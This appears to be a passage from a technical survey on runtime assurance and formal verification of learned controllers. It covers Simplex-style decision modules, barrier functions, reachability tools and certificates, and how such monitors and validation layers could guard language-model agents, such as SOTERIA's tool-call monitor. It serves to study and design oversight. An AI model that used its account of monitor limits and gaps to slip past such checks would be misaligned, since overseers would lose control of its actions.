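Musau and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier work that a decision module can be perfectly safe by always choosing the fallback. For example, a rover that always brakes avoids collisions but never reaches its destination. Designers therefore also want *transparency*, meaning that a planner keeps control as long as it behaves well.

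### Black-Box Simplex

Simplex requires a fallback with a safety proof, which is often hard to obtain. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that engineers can compute a fallback and a switching rule directly when the system and its constraints are linear, but have no direct method otherwise. Their design needs no proof about the fallback, because the decision module checks one concrete plan at a time while the system runs and always keeps the last plan that passed.

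The stored plan must be *permanently safe*. If the system executes its commands in order and then repeats the last one forever, it never enters a forbidden state, whatever disturbances the model allows. For the rover, "brake for five steps, then stand still" is such a plan when the wall is far enough away. Each turn has four steps:

1. The planner proposes one command.
2. The fallback builds a candidate plan that starts with this command and then tries to reach safety.
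3. The decision module checks whether the candidate is permanently safe. If so, the candidate replaces the stored plan. If not, the stored plan stays.
4. The module executes the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, it keeps that command and repeats it.

In the rover's case, each candidate consists of one more step at full speed, then five steps of braking, then standing still.

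| Distance to the wall | Candidate would stop at | Decision | Command executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 m | 0.33 m | accept | drive on |
| 0.53 m | 0.25 m | accept | drive on |
| 0.45 m | 0.17 m | reject | brake, from the stored plan |

At 0.45 metres, the module still has the rest of the plan it accepted one step earlier, which is to brake. The rover stops at 0.25 metres, as it would with a verified fallback.

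The proof shows by induction on the turns that the stored plan is always permanently safe from the current state. This holds at the start because an engineer supplies a permanently safe first plan, such as standing still. If it holds on some turn, it still holds after the update, which either keeps the stored plan or replaces it with one that has passed the check. The module then executes the plan's first command. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state because it leads only to states that the whole plan would have reached. So the claim holds on the next turn, and the system never enters a forbidden state.

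The safety proof assumes a correct check, an accurate model of the managed system and a safe first plan. It does not depend on the quality of the planner or the fallback, so it holds even if both output random numbers.

The module treats a missed deadline like a failed check. If the planner, the fallback or the check has not finished in time, the module abandons the calculation and executes the next command of the stored plan. This is similar to a timer with a fixed default action, except that the module has already checked the default for the current situation. If every later candidate fails or arrives late, the system executes the rest of the stored plan and then repeats its last command. The planner regains control as soon as a candidate passes.

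A module that rejected every candidate would also satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a transparency theorem as well. The system executes the planner's own command on every turn under three conditions:

- Every command the planner proposes leads to a state from which some permanently safe plan exists.
- The fallback finds a permanently safe plan starting with the planner's command whenever there is one.
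- The check accepts every permanently safe plan.

The proof combines these conditions to show that a plan exists, the fallback finds it, the check accepts it, and the plan's first command is the planner's. The conditions are much harder to meet than those for safety, because a safe check may reject good plans as long as it never accepts a bad one, whereas a transparent check must accept every good plan. Checks for complicated systems have to simplify, so designers let them err towards rejection and give up some transparency.

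### Simulated robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots started on a circle of radius 10 and had to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting short the optimisation each one runs. With seven robots, the fallback produced crossing paths on step 11, and the stored plan steered the robots apart. With twelve, the module rejected the proposed plan 10 times, every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. When the researchers added sensor error or disturbances, the module had to check a set of possible paths, which took about 2 milliseconds of a 300-millisecond control step.

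The check in the robot test can accept an unsafe plan, so the safety theorem does not apply to it. It requires that the robots keep their distance during the plan and that the straight lines along which they coast afterwards do not cross. Two robots driving towards each other in parallel lanes one unit apart pass this check, although they will come closer than 1.7 units. The check may never have accepted an unsafe plan in the tests, since the fallback sends the robots outwards from the circle. Calculating the closest approach of each pair would fix the problem.

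In the other simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, and the planner steered each one straight across. The fallback consisted of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original tables filled hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu advises one aircraft about one intruder, so the experimenters ran a copy for every pair. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet. It accepted a plan only if every pair was moving apart and flying almost level for the last several seconds. This test is sounder than the one for the robots, because two objects moving apart on straight courses at constant speed never approach each other again.

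| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks without the decision module | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks without the decision module caused much larger detours. The module overrode the planner only as much as the limit required.

The check may be too slow for 15 real aircraft. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so it would run less than four times faster than real time for all 15 if it handled them one after another. In a two-second control period, the module could then simulate about seven seconds of flight, but a candidate plan may have to cover much of the almost two minutes the aircraft need to cross the circle. If the check timed out, the aircraft would still be safe, but they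 would fly the first stored plan, which is to circle forever.

### Giving control back to the network

In the original Simplex design, the planner stayed disabled after a failure until somebody re-enabled it by hand. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex returns control to the planner automatically and retrains the network in the meantime.

The design uses hysteresis, meaning that the rule for returning control to the network is stricter than the rule for taking it away. At top speed, the network loses control to the fallback if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle (the tests added a centimetre for blind spots between sensors). The network gets control back at 0.81 metres, which leaves room for five steps at full speed. For systems without such a simple distance, the module simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control if no new switch to the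 fallback would occur. The return rule can't harm safety, because the module still checks every command.

While the fallback drives, the network keeps proposing commands that are not executed. A simulator predicts where each command would have led, and the training algorithm penalises those that would have taken the system outside the recoverable region. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, and these takeovers produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then compared the original and retrained networks without a monitor, from the same 1,000 starting points.

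| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Would have needed the fallback | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

These 71,000 updates, which came from situations the rover encountered, helped more than another 3 million steps of ordinary training. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test is weak evidence of how the new network would perform elsewhere.

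Phan and colleagues also show that training with a monitor can leave a network unsafe without it. On a simulated inverted pendulum, some networks learned from safe commands that replaced their unrecoverable ones, while others learned from a penalty for each unrecoverable command. When tested without the monitor, the networks trained on replacements made an unrecoverable move in all 1,000 runs because they had no examples of their own mistakes to learn from. The penalised networks made none.

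The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The experimenters started with a deliberately under-trained network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. It switches the insulin pump off, because an excessive dose can't be removed, and it protects only against low blood sugar. If the pump stayed off permanently, blood sugar would eventually rise too high, and the proof does not cover that upper limit.

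### Barrier functions and shields

Simulating ahead on every turn can be expensive. Engineers can instead do most of the work beforehand with a *barrier function* (or barrier certificate), a number $h$ that is negative in every forbidden state and can't fall below zero while the fallback is in control. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, state the second requirement as

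$$\dot h(x) + \sigma(h(x)) \ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The closer $h$ comes to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. For the rover at distance $d$ from the wall,

$$h = d - 0.2 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

works. Under full braking, $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and the braking distance shrinks at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. At constant speed $h$ falls by 0.08 on every step. At 0.45 metres it is only 0.05, so the module has to switch, as before.

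Damare and colleagues turn any such function into a switching rule. They predict $h$ one step ahead with a Taylor series, subtract an upper bound on the error, and switch to the fallback if the result is not positive. They also switch if the state is so near the edge of its operating range that the error bound might not hold. Their proof treats the prediction for the end of the step as a lower limit for the whole step, which is not quite right, because $h$ could drop below zero during the step and recover by its end. Taking the minimum of the series over the step would fix this.

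Damare and colleagues applied the rule to a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, where a neural network kept the voltage of a solar inverter within 3 per cent of its target. To test how early the rule intervenes, they replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched to the fallback after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have left the safe range after 130.2. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the margin was about 9 milliseconds. In ordinary runs the module never intervened, and the neural network settled the voltage in 68 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the fallback. They also searched for inputs that would make the neural network issue an unrecoverable command. At most 0.008 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the module switched in time.

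A barrier function can also correct a command instead of replacing it. A *safety filter* searches for the command closest to the planner's that still satisfies the inequality. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), the filter must solve an optimisation problem on every turn, which may have no solution or take too long to solve, and near the boundary the filter can switch on and off rapidly. A system can also mix the two controllers' commands in varying proportions. Proofs for mixtures are difficult because two reasonable commands can cancel each other. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average drives into it.

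A *shield* does the same job for systems with a finite number of states and actions. The engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, and software calculates which actions to block in each state. Suppose an agent restarts the three copies of a database, at least one of which must always be running. A restart takes one turn, at most one copy crashes per turn, and a crashed copy is back by the end of the following turn. The software marks the state with no running copies as forbidden, then marks the state with one as unsafe, because a crash could leave none whatever the agent does. With two copies running, it allows waiting but blocks restarts, because a restart and a crash together would leave none. With three, it allows both. The agent can follow any policy within these limits.

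### Choosing among several fallbacks

A fallback that can recover from only a few situations makes the decision module intervene early and often. Jäger and colleagues therefore gave two fallbacks to a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. One drove slowly and could recover from larger errors, while the other drove faster and returned to the path sooner.

Before deployment, software calculated each fallback's recovery region, the set of states from which it could recover, for each range of path curvature. This took about 100 minutes per fallback. While driving, the robot looks up the regions for the curvatures just ahead. The module accepts the planner's command if at least one fallback could recover from the predicted state, and otherwise hands control to the last fallback that could. During a recovery, the module may switch to a faster fallback once the robot is inside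 that fallback's region, but it never switches back to a slower one, which limits the number of switches.

In 1,000 simulated runs with a steering fault, the robot with both fallbacks stayed within 0.97 metres of the path. With both fallbacks, the planner kept control until the error reached 0.44 metres on average, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each fallback alone. In these runs the module predicted only one 0.05-second step ahead, which is all the theory requires.

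On the physical robot, the one-step check failed, with errors of up to 11 metres, because the equations did not include wheel slip or motor delay. With a ten-step prediction, each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit, but the combination broke it in 3 of 43 interventions. Only the 15-step prediction kept every configuration within 0.69 metres. A neural network then drove an urban track with a 12-step prediction. Over three runs, the error stayed below 0.42 metres, with about one brief intervention per run. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond period.

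The experimenters found the figure of 15 steps by testing, not by proof. The physical robot's safety therefore depends on those tests, even though the decision module implements a proven rule.

### Predicting what a software agent's commands will do

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether Simplex transfers to language-model agents, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. The proofs above hold whatever causes a bad proposal, so this difference does not affect them. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible failures at design time. Runtime checks don't need such a list, which is a reason to use them, but they do need a prediction of each command's effects and a safe state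 in which the system can remain.

Two lines of physics predict the effects of the rover's actions, but a shell command can change almost anything on a computer, including how later commands behave. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose an explicit *symbolic world model*, a machine-readable description of the objects in a system, their relations and the constraints on them. Language models and similar networks would help build this description but would not control the system directly, and a Simplex layer would guard the system while it runs. They acknowledge that the description inherits the errors of the networks used to build it.

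*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a more modest arrangement for an agent that looks after the power systems of a vehicle fleet. An execution gateway checks the format and preconditions of each command and tries it in a simulator before sending it to a vehicle, and a separate supervisor can halt the agent. The simulated run catches mistakes that the simulator can represent.

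When several agents act at once, actions that each pass a check can be unsafe together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of $100,000 and spend at the same time. If $40,000 is already spent and each agent requests another $40,000, each request passes its own check, but together they bring the total to $120,000. The Black-Box Simplex proof assumes that only the checked command and the modelled disturbances change the state. The monitor can restore this condition by approving requests one at a time and reserving the money with each approval.

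The finite catalogue of Prinos and colleagues avoids much of the difficulty, because engineers only have to predict the effects of the listed actions.

### Undo as a fallback

The second requirement is harder to meet. A parked rover is safe indefinitely, but many software systems have no comparable safe state. An agent that stops halfway through an order may leave a customer charged for goods that never ship. A web service whose control loop does nothing during a traffic surge soon exceeds its limit. Even if the service leaves out optional content, it is safe only while traffic stays below what the servers can then handle.

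Undoing actions can substitute for a checked fallback. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) requires that the system can reverse every autonomous action within five minutes of detecting a problem. Before acting, the agent must have either a saved copy of the previous state or a tested compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. Irreversible actions go to a human, however minor they are. For a transaction with several steps, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. If an agent has reserved stock and charged a card, and shipping then fails, the system refunds the card and then releases the stock.

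The induction from Black-Box Simplex carries over with one change. The stored plan is a list of undo steps, and every new action adds its own undo step to the front. If each undo step reverses its action, running the list always returns the system to a known good state.

This guarantee is weaker than the rover's because it allows the system to enter a bad state and be repaired afterwards. In the earlier example, a language model mistakenly sets the target processor load to 120 per cent and the scaling rule cuts the fleet to three servers. If the correction comes after five minutes, 1,800 requests are waiting and the delay has reached a minute. Restoring the old target does not undo the delays customers have already had. An undo step can also fail if someone has acted in the meantime, for example by shipping the goods or reading the email.

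### A validation stage between planning and execution

Goujon's AAM/5C model also adds a stage to the MAPE-K loop. The language model can only propose a plan, and between deliberation and execution a separate layer checks that plan against deterministic rules. If the rules permit the action, another component issues a single-use token for that action that expires in less than a second. A checkpoint in front of the resource rejects any command that doesn't match its token. Missing information counts against the plan. In Goujon's example of a price discount, an agent that omits a required score gets the stricter limit, so it gains nothing by leaving it out.

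If the validating layer fails, the checkpoint refuses an action unless the layer has approved it in advance, which it can do only for low-risk and moderate-risk actions. The token issuer grants a permit with a quota and a short expiry time for each advance approval. Like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, these permits are approvals obtained early for use when the checker is unavailable. But unlike a stored plan, a permit only allows an action and does not specify what the system should do. After a refusal, the managed system has no command to follow until the language model proposes an acceptable action.

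AAM/5C therefore covers the decision module but not the fallback controller, and an engineer would have to add one for any system that can't safely wait. The model is also purely conceptual. Goujon gives a 500-millisecond target for authorising an action but no measurements.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built and tested a system that helps an agent continue after a monitor blocks one of its tool calls. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan as a diagram of states and conditional tool calls. A program verifier then checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the rules. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. During execution, the monitor checks each call against the rules and the calls made so far. If it blocks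 a call, the agent looks for another path in the verified plan.

Checking the whole plan also lets the verifier require actions, not just prohibit them. A monitor can block a file write that breaks a rule, but it can't force an agent to read the file back. A verified plan can include that step on every path.

On 207 tasks in airline service, retail and file handling, with four language models, no run with Soteria broke a rule. The best alternative system avoided violations on 93 per cent of tasks in one benchmark. The monitor accounts for most of Soteria's result. On the airline tasks, verified plans without the monitor still led to 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash, because the model carrying out the plan could depart from it.

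The count of zero violations is less informative than it looks, because He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. A mistake that no rule describes would not be counted. They also corrected errors in some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The completion rates are better evidence. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88 per cent of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56 per cent for the best alternative.

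On the file-handling tasks, Soteria lowered the model's completion rate from 30 to 19 per cent, although without any safeguard the model completed only 12 per cent without breaking a rule. The airline and retail tasks also let an agent stop safely before its first change, since declining a cancellation leaves the booking as it was. A loop that manages a live service needs a fallback that acts.

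## Computer verification of the trained network itself

Runtime assurance does not examine a network's internals. Verification uses a program to prove, from the trained weights and equations for the managed system, that the network and the system form a stable or safe loop. If the proof succeeds, the network can act without a monitor wherever the equations hold. Engineers mainly do this by computing every state the loop can reach or by finding a Lyapunov function that fits the network.

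### Computing every state the loop can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and calculates, for each turn of the loop, a new set that is certain to contain every state the loop could then be in. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, no run from any of the starting states reaches one. The racing car of Musau and colleagues made this calculation while driving, but here the engineer makes it once, before deployment.

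A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the method on the web service. Its input is the error $e$ in the response time, in milliseconds, and its output is a correction $c$:

$$h_1 = \max(0, e), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -e), \qquad c = \tfrac12(h_1 - h_2)$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, called ReLU, is one of the most common in neural networks. Suppose the service responds so that the next error is $e - c$. A reader can see that $c$ is always $e/2$, so the error halves every turn. In networks where nobody can see such a relationship by inspection, a verification program has to work it out layer by layer.

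If the error starts anywhere between −100 and 100, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 100, and the program correctly finds that the correction lies between −50 and 50. But when it subtracts the correction's range from the error's, it gets a new error between −150 and 150, although the true range is −50 to 50. The upper limit of 150 comes from combining an error of 100 with a correction of −50, which the network makes only when the error is −100. The next turn starts from this overly wide range, so the excess compounds.

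Better tools keep each bound as a formula in $e$ instead of a number. Between −100 and 100, $h_1$ lies above the line $e/2$ and below the line $(e+100)/2$, and $h_2$ lies between $-e/2$ and $(100-e)/2$. Putting these into the formula for $c$ gives

$$\tfrac{e}{2} - 25 \;\le\; c \;\le\; \tfrac{e}{2} + 25$$

The new error therefore lies within 25 of $e/2$, and so between −75 and 75.

| Method | Largest error after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
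|---|---|---|
| True value | 50 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Plain ranges | 150 ms | 5,767 ms |
| Bounds as formulas in $e$ | 75 ms | 5.6 ms |

The program can also split the starting set and calculate bounds for each part separately. For errors between 0 and 100, $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ equals $e$, so the bounds are exact, and the same holds for negative errors. In a larger network, every neuron that could be on or off may need such a split, and $k$ such neurons can produce up to $2^k$ cases.

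With several state variables, the shape used to store the set adds to the overestimate. Suppose the loop rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step and the program stores each set as a box aligned with the axes. A box that encloses a tilted square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square, so after eight steps the stored box is 16 times too wide, even though the true set is back where it began. To limit this growth, the tools use more flexible shapes and polynomials with an error term.

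Most results of this kind cover a limited time. They hold forever only if the set of possible states after some turn fits inside the starting set, because the same argument then repeats. In the example, the range after one turn, ±75, fits inside the starting range of ±100, so the error never exceeds 100 milliseconds, a bound that could not be proved with plain ranges.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

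*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth edition of an annual competition for tools that verify control loops with neural controllers. The competition ran four tools on 12 problems, all on the same server. For each problem, a tool may prove that the requirement holds, find a run that breaks it, or reach no conclusion. The table gives the time three of the tools took on some of the problems.

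| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a car to a goal | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
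| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no conclusion |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | no conclusion | no result | no conclusion |

None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The problems were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems had hardly changed, although JuliaReach had become much faster on several.

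The quadrotor has 12 state variables, the most of any problem in the table, but its proof lets only six of them vary at the start. The positions and velocities can each vary by 0.4 in either direction, while all six angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so the proof does not cover a drone that begins with a tilt of one degree. CROWN-Reach had to split this starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the range from 0.4 to 0.004, which reduces the volume of the set in the six varying dimensions by a factor of a trillion.

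No tool has solved spacecraft docking, although it looks easier, with four state variables and a linear equation of motion. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this non-linear requirement. The starting set probably matters too, because in its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 against a limit of 0.403. That leaves a margin of less than 2 per cent before the tool's sets have grown at all. When JuliaReach's developers halved the starting speeds, the tool finished the proof in 7 seconds.

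Long runs with frequent corrections are also hard, because looseness can build up at every turn. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds and has to be checked for ten seconds, which is 500 turns, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA proved the requirement only for a starting set 40 per cent as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

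The training method strongly affects how hard a network is to verify. The two robot controllers in the table have the same size and task, but the developers trained one of them on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training, since a tool may be unable to verify a network trained only for performance, even if the network is safe.

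### Training a second network as the certificate

A Lyapunov function gives a guarantee with no time limit, and the program does not have to follow the loop step by step. An engineer can calculate one for a linear loop but can rarely write one down for a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. Chang, Roohi and Gao did this in 2019, using a solver to look for counterexamples, and most later work follows the same pattern.

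In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and its certificate together. They design the certificate to measure the total error that a state accumulates before it returns to the target. In the small network above, an error of 100 milliseconds is followed by 50, 25 and so on, for a total of 200. After one turn, the remaining total is 100. The total falls on every turn by exactly the current error, so it is a Lyapunov function. For a state that never returns, the total is infinite. Li and colleagues map these totals to the range from 0 to 1, where 1 marks the states from which the loop cannot recover.

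Their method then has four steps:

1. Train both networks on a mixture of states from inside and outside the region where the loop currently recovers. Simulate the loop at intervals and enlarge the training region to cover the paths it takes.
2. Search for counterexamples, meaning states where the certificate fails to fall. The search climbs towards the worst violation it can find.
3. Retrain on these states, and repeat until the search finds no more.
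4. Run a verification program over the whole region.

The last step is necessary because the search in step 2 checks only individual points and can miss a violation between them. The program divides the region into boxes and calculates an upper bound on the certificate's rate of change in each box, using bounds like those in the reachability example. A box is finished if its bound is negative; otherwise, the program splits the box and tries again. The number of boxes can grow very fast with the number of state variables, since ten slices per variable make 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes one remedy, using limits on how sharply a network can curve so that the program can verify larger boxes at once.

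Nearly all such proofs leave out a small region around the target. Suppose, for example, that training leaves a slight flaw in the small network, so that it corrects by half the error plus 1 millisecond. The next error is then $e/2 - 1$. The loop settles at −2 milliseconds instead of 0, so no certificate can prove that the error goes to zero. But the size of the error falls by at least half a millisecond on every turn while it is between 3 and 100 milliseconds, so an engineer can prove that the loop gets within 3 milliseconds of the target and stays there. Li and colleagues avoid this flaw by subtracting the controller's output at the target, which makes the correction there exactly right. Their certificate network can still be slightly off near the target, so they exclude a small region too.

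*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) covers an iron ball that a magnet holds in the air, a system with three state variables. A solver checked the Lyapunov condition away from the target, and linear analysis closed the remaining gap around the target. The ball recovered from a larger region than the proof guaranteed.

Li and colleagues report certified regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, and checks that ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, the solver used in much of the earlier work. These speedups apply only to the systems they could verify. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit of the whole approach at six to twelve state variables.

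*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) uses a related certificate, which shows that any two runs of the loop draw closer together. In under ten minutes of training, the method produced a controller for a quadrotor with ten state variables and a verified region in all ten dimensions. The check examines $2^n$ corner cases for $n$ state variables. The quadrotor has 1,024 cases, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel, but a system with 30 state variables has more than a billion.

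### What the proof takes from the model

All of these programs prove a statement about the weights and the equations together, but they do not check whether the equations describe the real system.

For example, the proof for the small network no longer applies to the web service once the operator relaxes the target to one second, the change that made the fixed rule oscillate. With a verified network, the system therefore still has to stay inside an operating region.

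Sometimes the model of the controlled system is an approximation chosen to make verification easier. One problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is to verify the Lyapunov stability of a neural controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The team that proposed it replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, because verification programs handle ReLU more easily than sines and cosines. A proof therefore applies only to the system with that network in place of the equations. To extend it to the drone, an engineer would need a bound on the difference between the two and a certificate with enough margin to absorb it.

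A proof also depends on the timing it assumes for the controller. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only analyse controllers that act continuously, and it produced a run in which the same weights do not reach the safe range in time. The controller failed the requirement even though it was acting faster. A control loop that misses deadlines also departs from the timing assumed in the proof.

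The assumptions about the surroundings can be narrow too. In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead is between 79 and 100 metres away and brakes with a fixed command of −2. The proof covers the next five seconds of that one manoeuvre, so harder braking requires another proof.

### Why these methods do not reach a language model

A small trained policy for the web service, such as the one with two layers of 64 neurons described earlier, is the same size as the robot controllers in the competition. If the engineer has a good model of the service, these tools may well be able to verify the policy. This reasoning does not extend to a language model used as the planner.

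Size is the most obvious obstacle, since a language model has billions of weights. Verifying even plain ReLU networks is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take time exponential in the number of neurons. A language model also runs its whole network once for each token, and each run depends on the tokens before it, so a 500-token plan is a chain of 500 passes.

The proofs above treat the controller as a function with one output for each input, but a language model that samples its words gives some probability to almost every possible reply. A proof that covers every possible reply would therefore have to include nearly all bad plans. An engineer can switch sampling off, but the other obstacles remain.

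The set of possible inputs is even harder to define. A program can push a set such as "every load between 30 and 44 requests per second" through a network, but there is no comparable set for log files, error messages and user instructions. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take $10^{80}$ forms, and a short distance between two messages in the network's internal numbers is weak evidence that they mean the same thing.

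Finally, a reachability tool needs an equation for the next state after each action, and shell commands and configuration edits have none. Without one, even a perfect analysis of the weights would describe only the text that comes out. Zheng and colleagues conclude that formal verification faces severe problems of both scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to large models. They recommend using these models as assistants whose output a separate program checks. (The Lean-checked proof for an agent that configures intrusion detection avoids these obstacles because it concerns the agent's permitted actions and makes no statement about its weights.)

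### Letting the language model write the controller

If the language model does its work before deployment, the verifier only has to check what the model wrote. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a certificate and, where the controlled system needs one, a control rule. Both are short formulas, far smaller than even the networks above.

One of their examples has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed the control rule

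$$u_0 = -\frac{x_1}{1+x_1^2}, \qquad u_1 = -\frac{x_2}{1+x_2^2}$$

and the barrier function $B = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The system then had to prove four statements:

- The commands stay within their limits of −1 and 1.
- $B$ is at least zero at every starting state.
- $B$ is negative everywhere in the forbidden disc.
- Wherever $B$ is zero, the loop makes it rise.

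Together these mean that the state starts inside the circle, the forbidden disc lies outside it, and the loop pushes the state inwards whenever it touches the circle. Ordinary solvers proved three of the statements by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. The last statement contains a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it timed out after 30 seconds, so the system passed it to Lean, where a language model wrote a proof. The first two attempts failed because of errors in names and syntax, and the third showed that $B$ rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

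The language model cannot weaken the task, because the system fixes the theorem before the proof begins, accepts only the proof itself, and rejects placeholders and extra axioms. If a solver finds a counterexample, the model receives it and proposes another certificate.

The system verified 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had a single attempt with no feedback. On 14 new problems with five to ten state variables, it verified 8. Most failures were timeouts. Successful runs took about eight minutes on average, which is far too slow for a 15-second cycle but fast enough for a controller that an engineer deploys once and replaces occasionally.

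Cao and colleagues also show that "verified" can mean different things. They ran five existing methods on the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle. The methods verified 19 under their own conditions, which included leaving out a region around the target or allowing a numerical tolerance. Only 11 of those certificates passed a check against the exact conditions, under which LLM2Cert verified 40.

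A proof in Lean still depends on definitions that people wrote, and *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* points out that a slightly altered definition can make a false statement provable. The paper's library includes a version of Lyapunov's theorem that covers smooth loops, discrete loops, and loops that jump between modes. It also includes the *small-gain theorem*, which applies to two components that feed each other. If one magnifies its input by at most $\gamma_1$ and the other by at most $\gamma_2$, the loop is stable when $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$. With gains of 0.5 and 1.6, for example, the product is 0.8 and a disturbance to one component's input can grow at most fivefold. An engineer could use the theorem to combine a verified bound on a small network with a separate bound on the managed system.

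The mathematical collection that the library builds on has no theorem that solutions of a differential equation exist for all time, so a proof in the library that such an equation's resting point is stable still needs an unproved assumption. Cao and colleagues assume that the solution exists. A loop that acts in separate steps, like the web service, does not have this problem because each state is calculated from the last.

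For the web service, the engineer would specify the queue model, the traffic range and the response-time limit. The language model would propose a scaling rule and a certificate, and the loop would run the rule only after the checks succeed. The rule would react as fast as any hand-written one, and its stability would not depend on the language model's speed, provider or next answer. But the rule could respond only to the measurements the engineer gave it, so it could not read an unfamiliar error message during an outage. If traffic left the range covered by the proof, the service would need a fallback until someone had verified a new rule.

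## Probabilistic guarantees for language-model agents and their tests

When a language model writes a scaling rule before deployment, other software can check the rule once. An agent that plans on every turn has no fixed rule to check in advance, and because it samples its words, it has some chance of producing almost any plan. Unless ordinary code can block a plan before it reaches the managed system, the strongest possible guarantee is that the agent will rarely violate a constraint.

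A probabilistic guarantee must specify the number of steps it covers as well as a probability. An agent that has a 99 per cent chance of following its rules on each step, independently of the others, has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a violation.

### A promise in three numbers

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, puts the promise into three numbers, $p$, $\delta$ and $k$. The contract is a list of rules that software can check after every step. Hard rules, such as never leaking personal data, allow no exceptions. Soft rules, such as keeping a professional tone, allow short lapses. An agent satisfies the contract over a session of given length if two things hold:

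- With probability at least $p$, it obeys every hard rule on every step.
- With probability at least $p$, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below $1-\delta$, that share is back to at least $1-\delta$ within $k$ steps.

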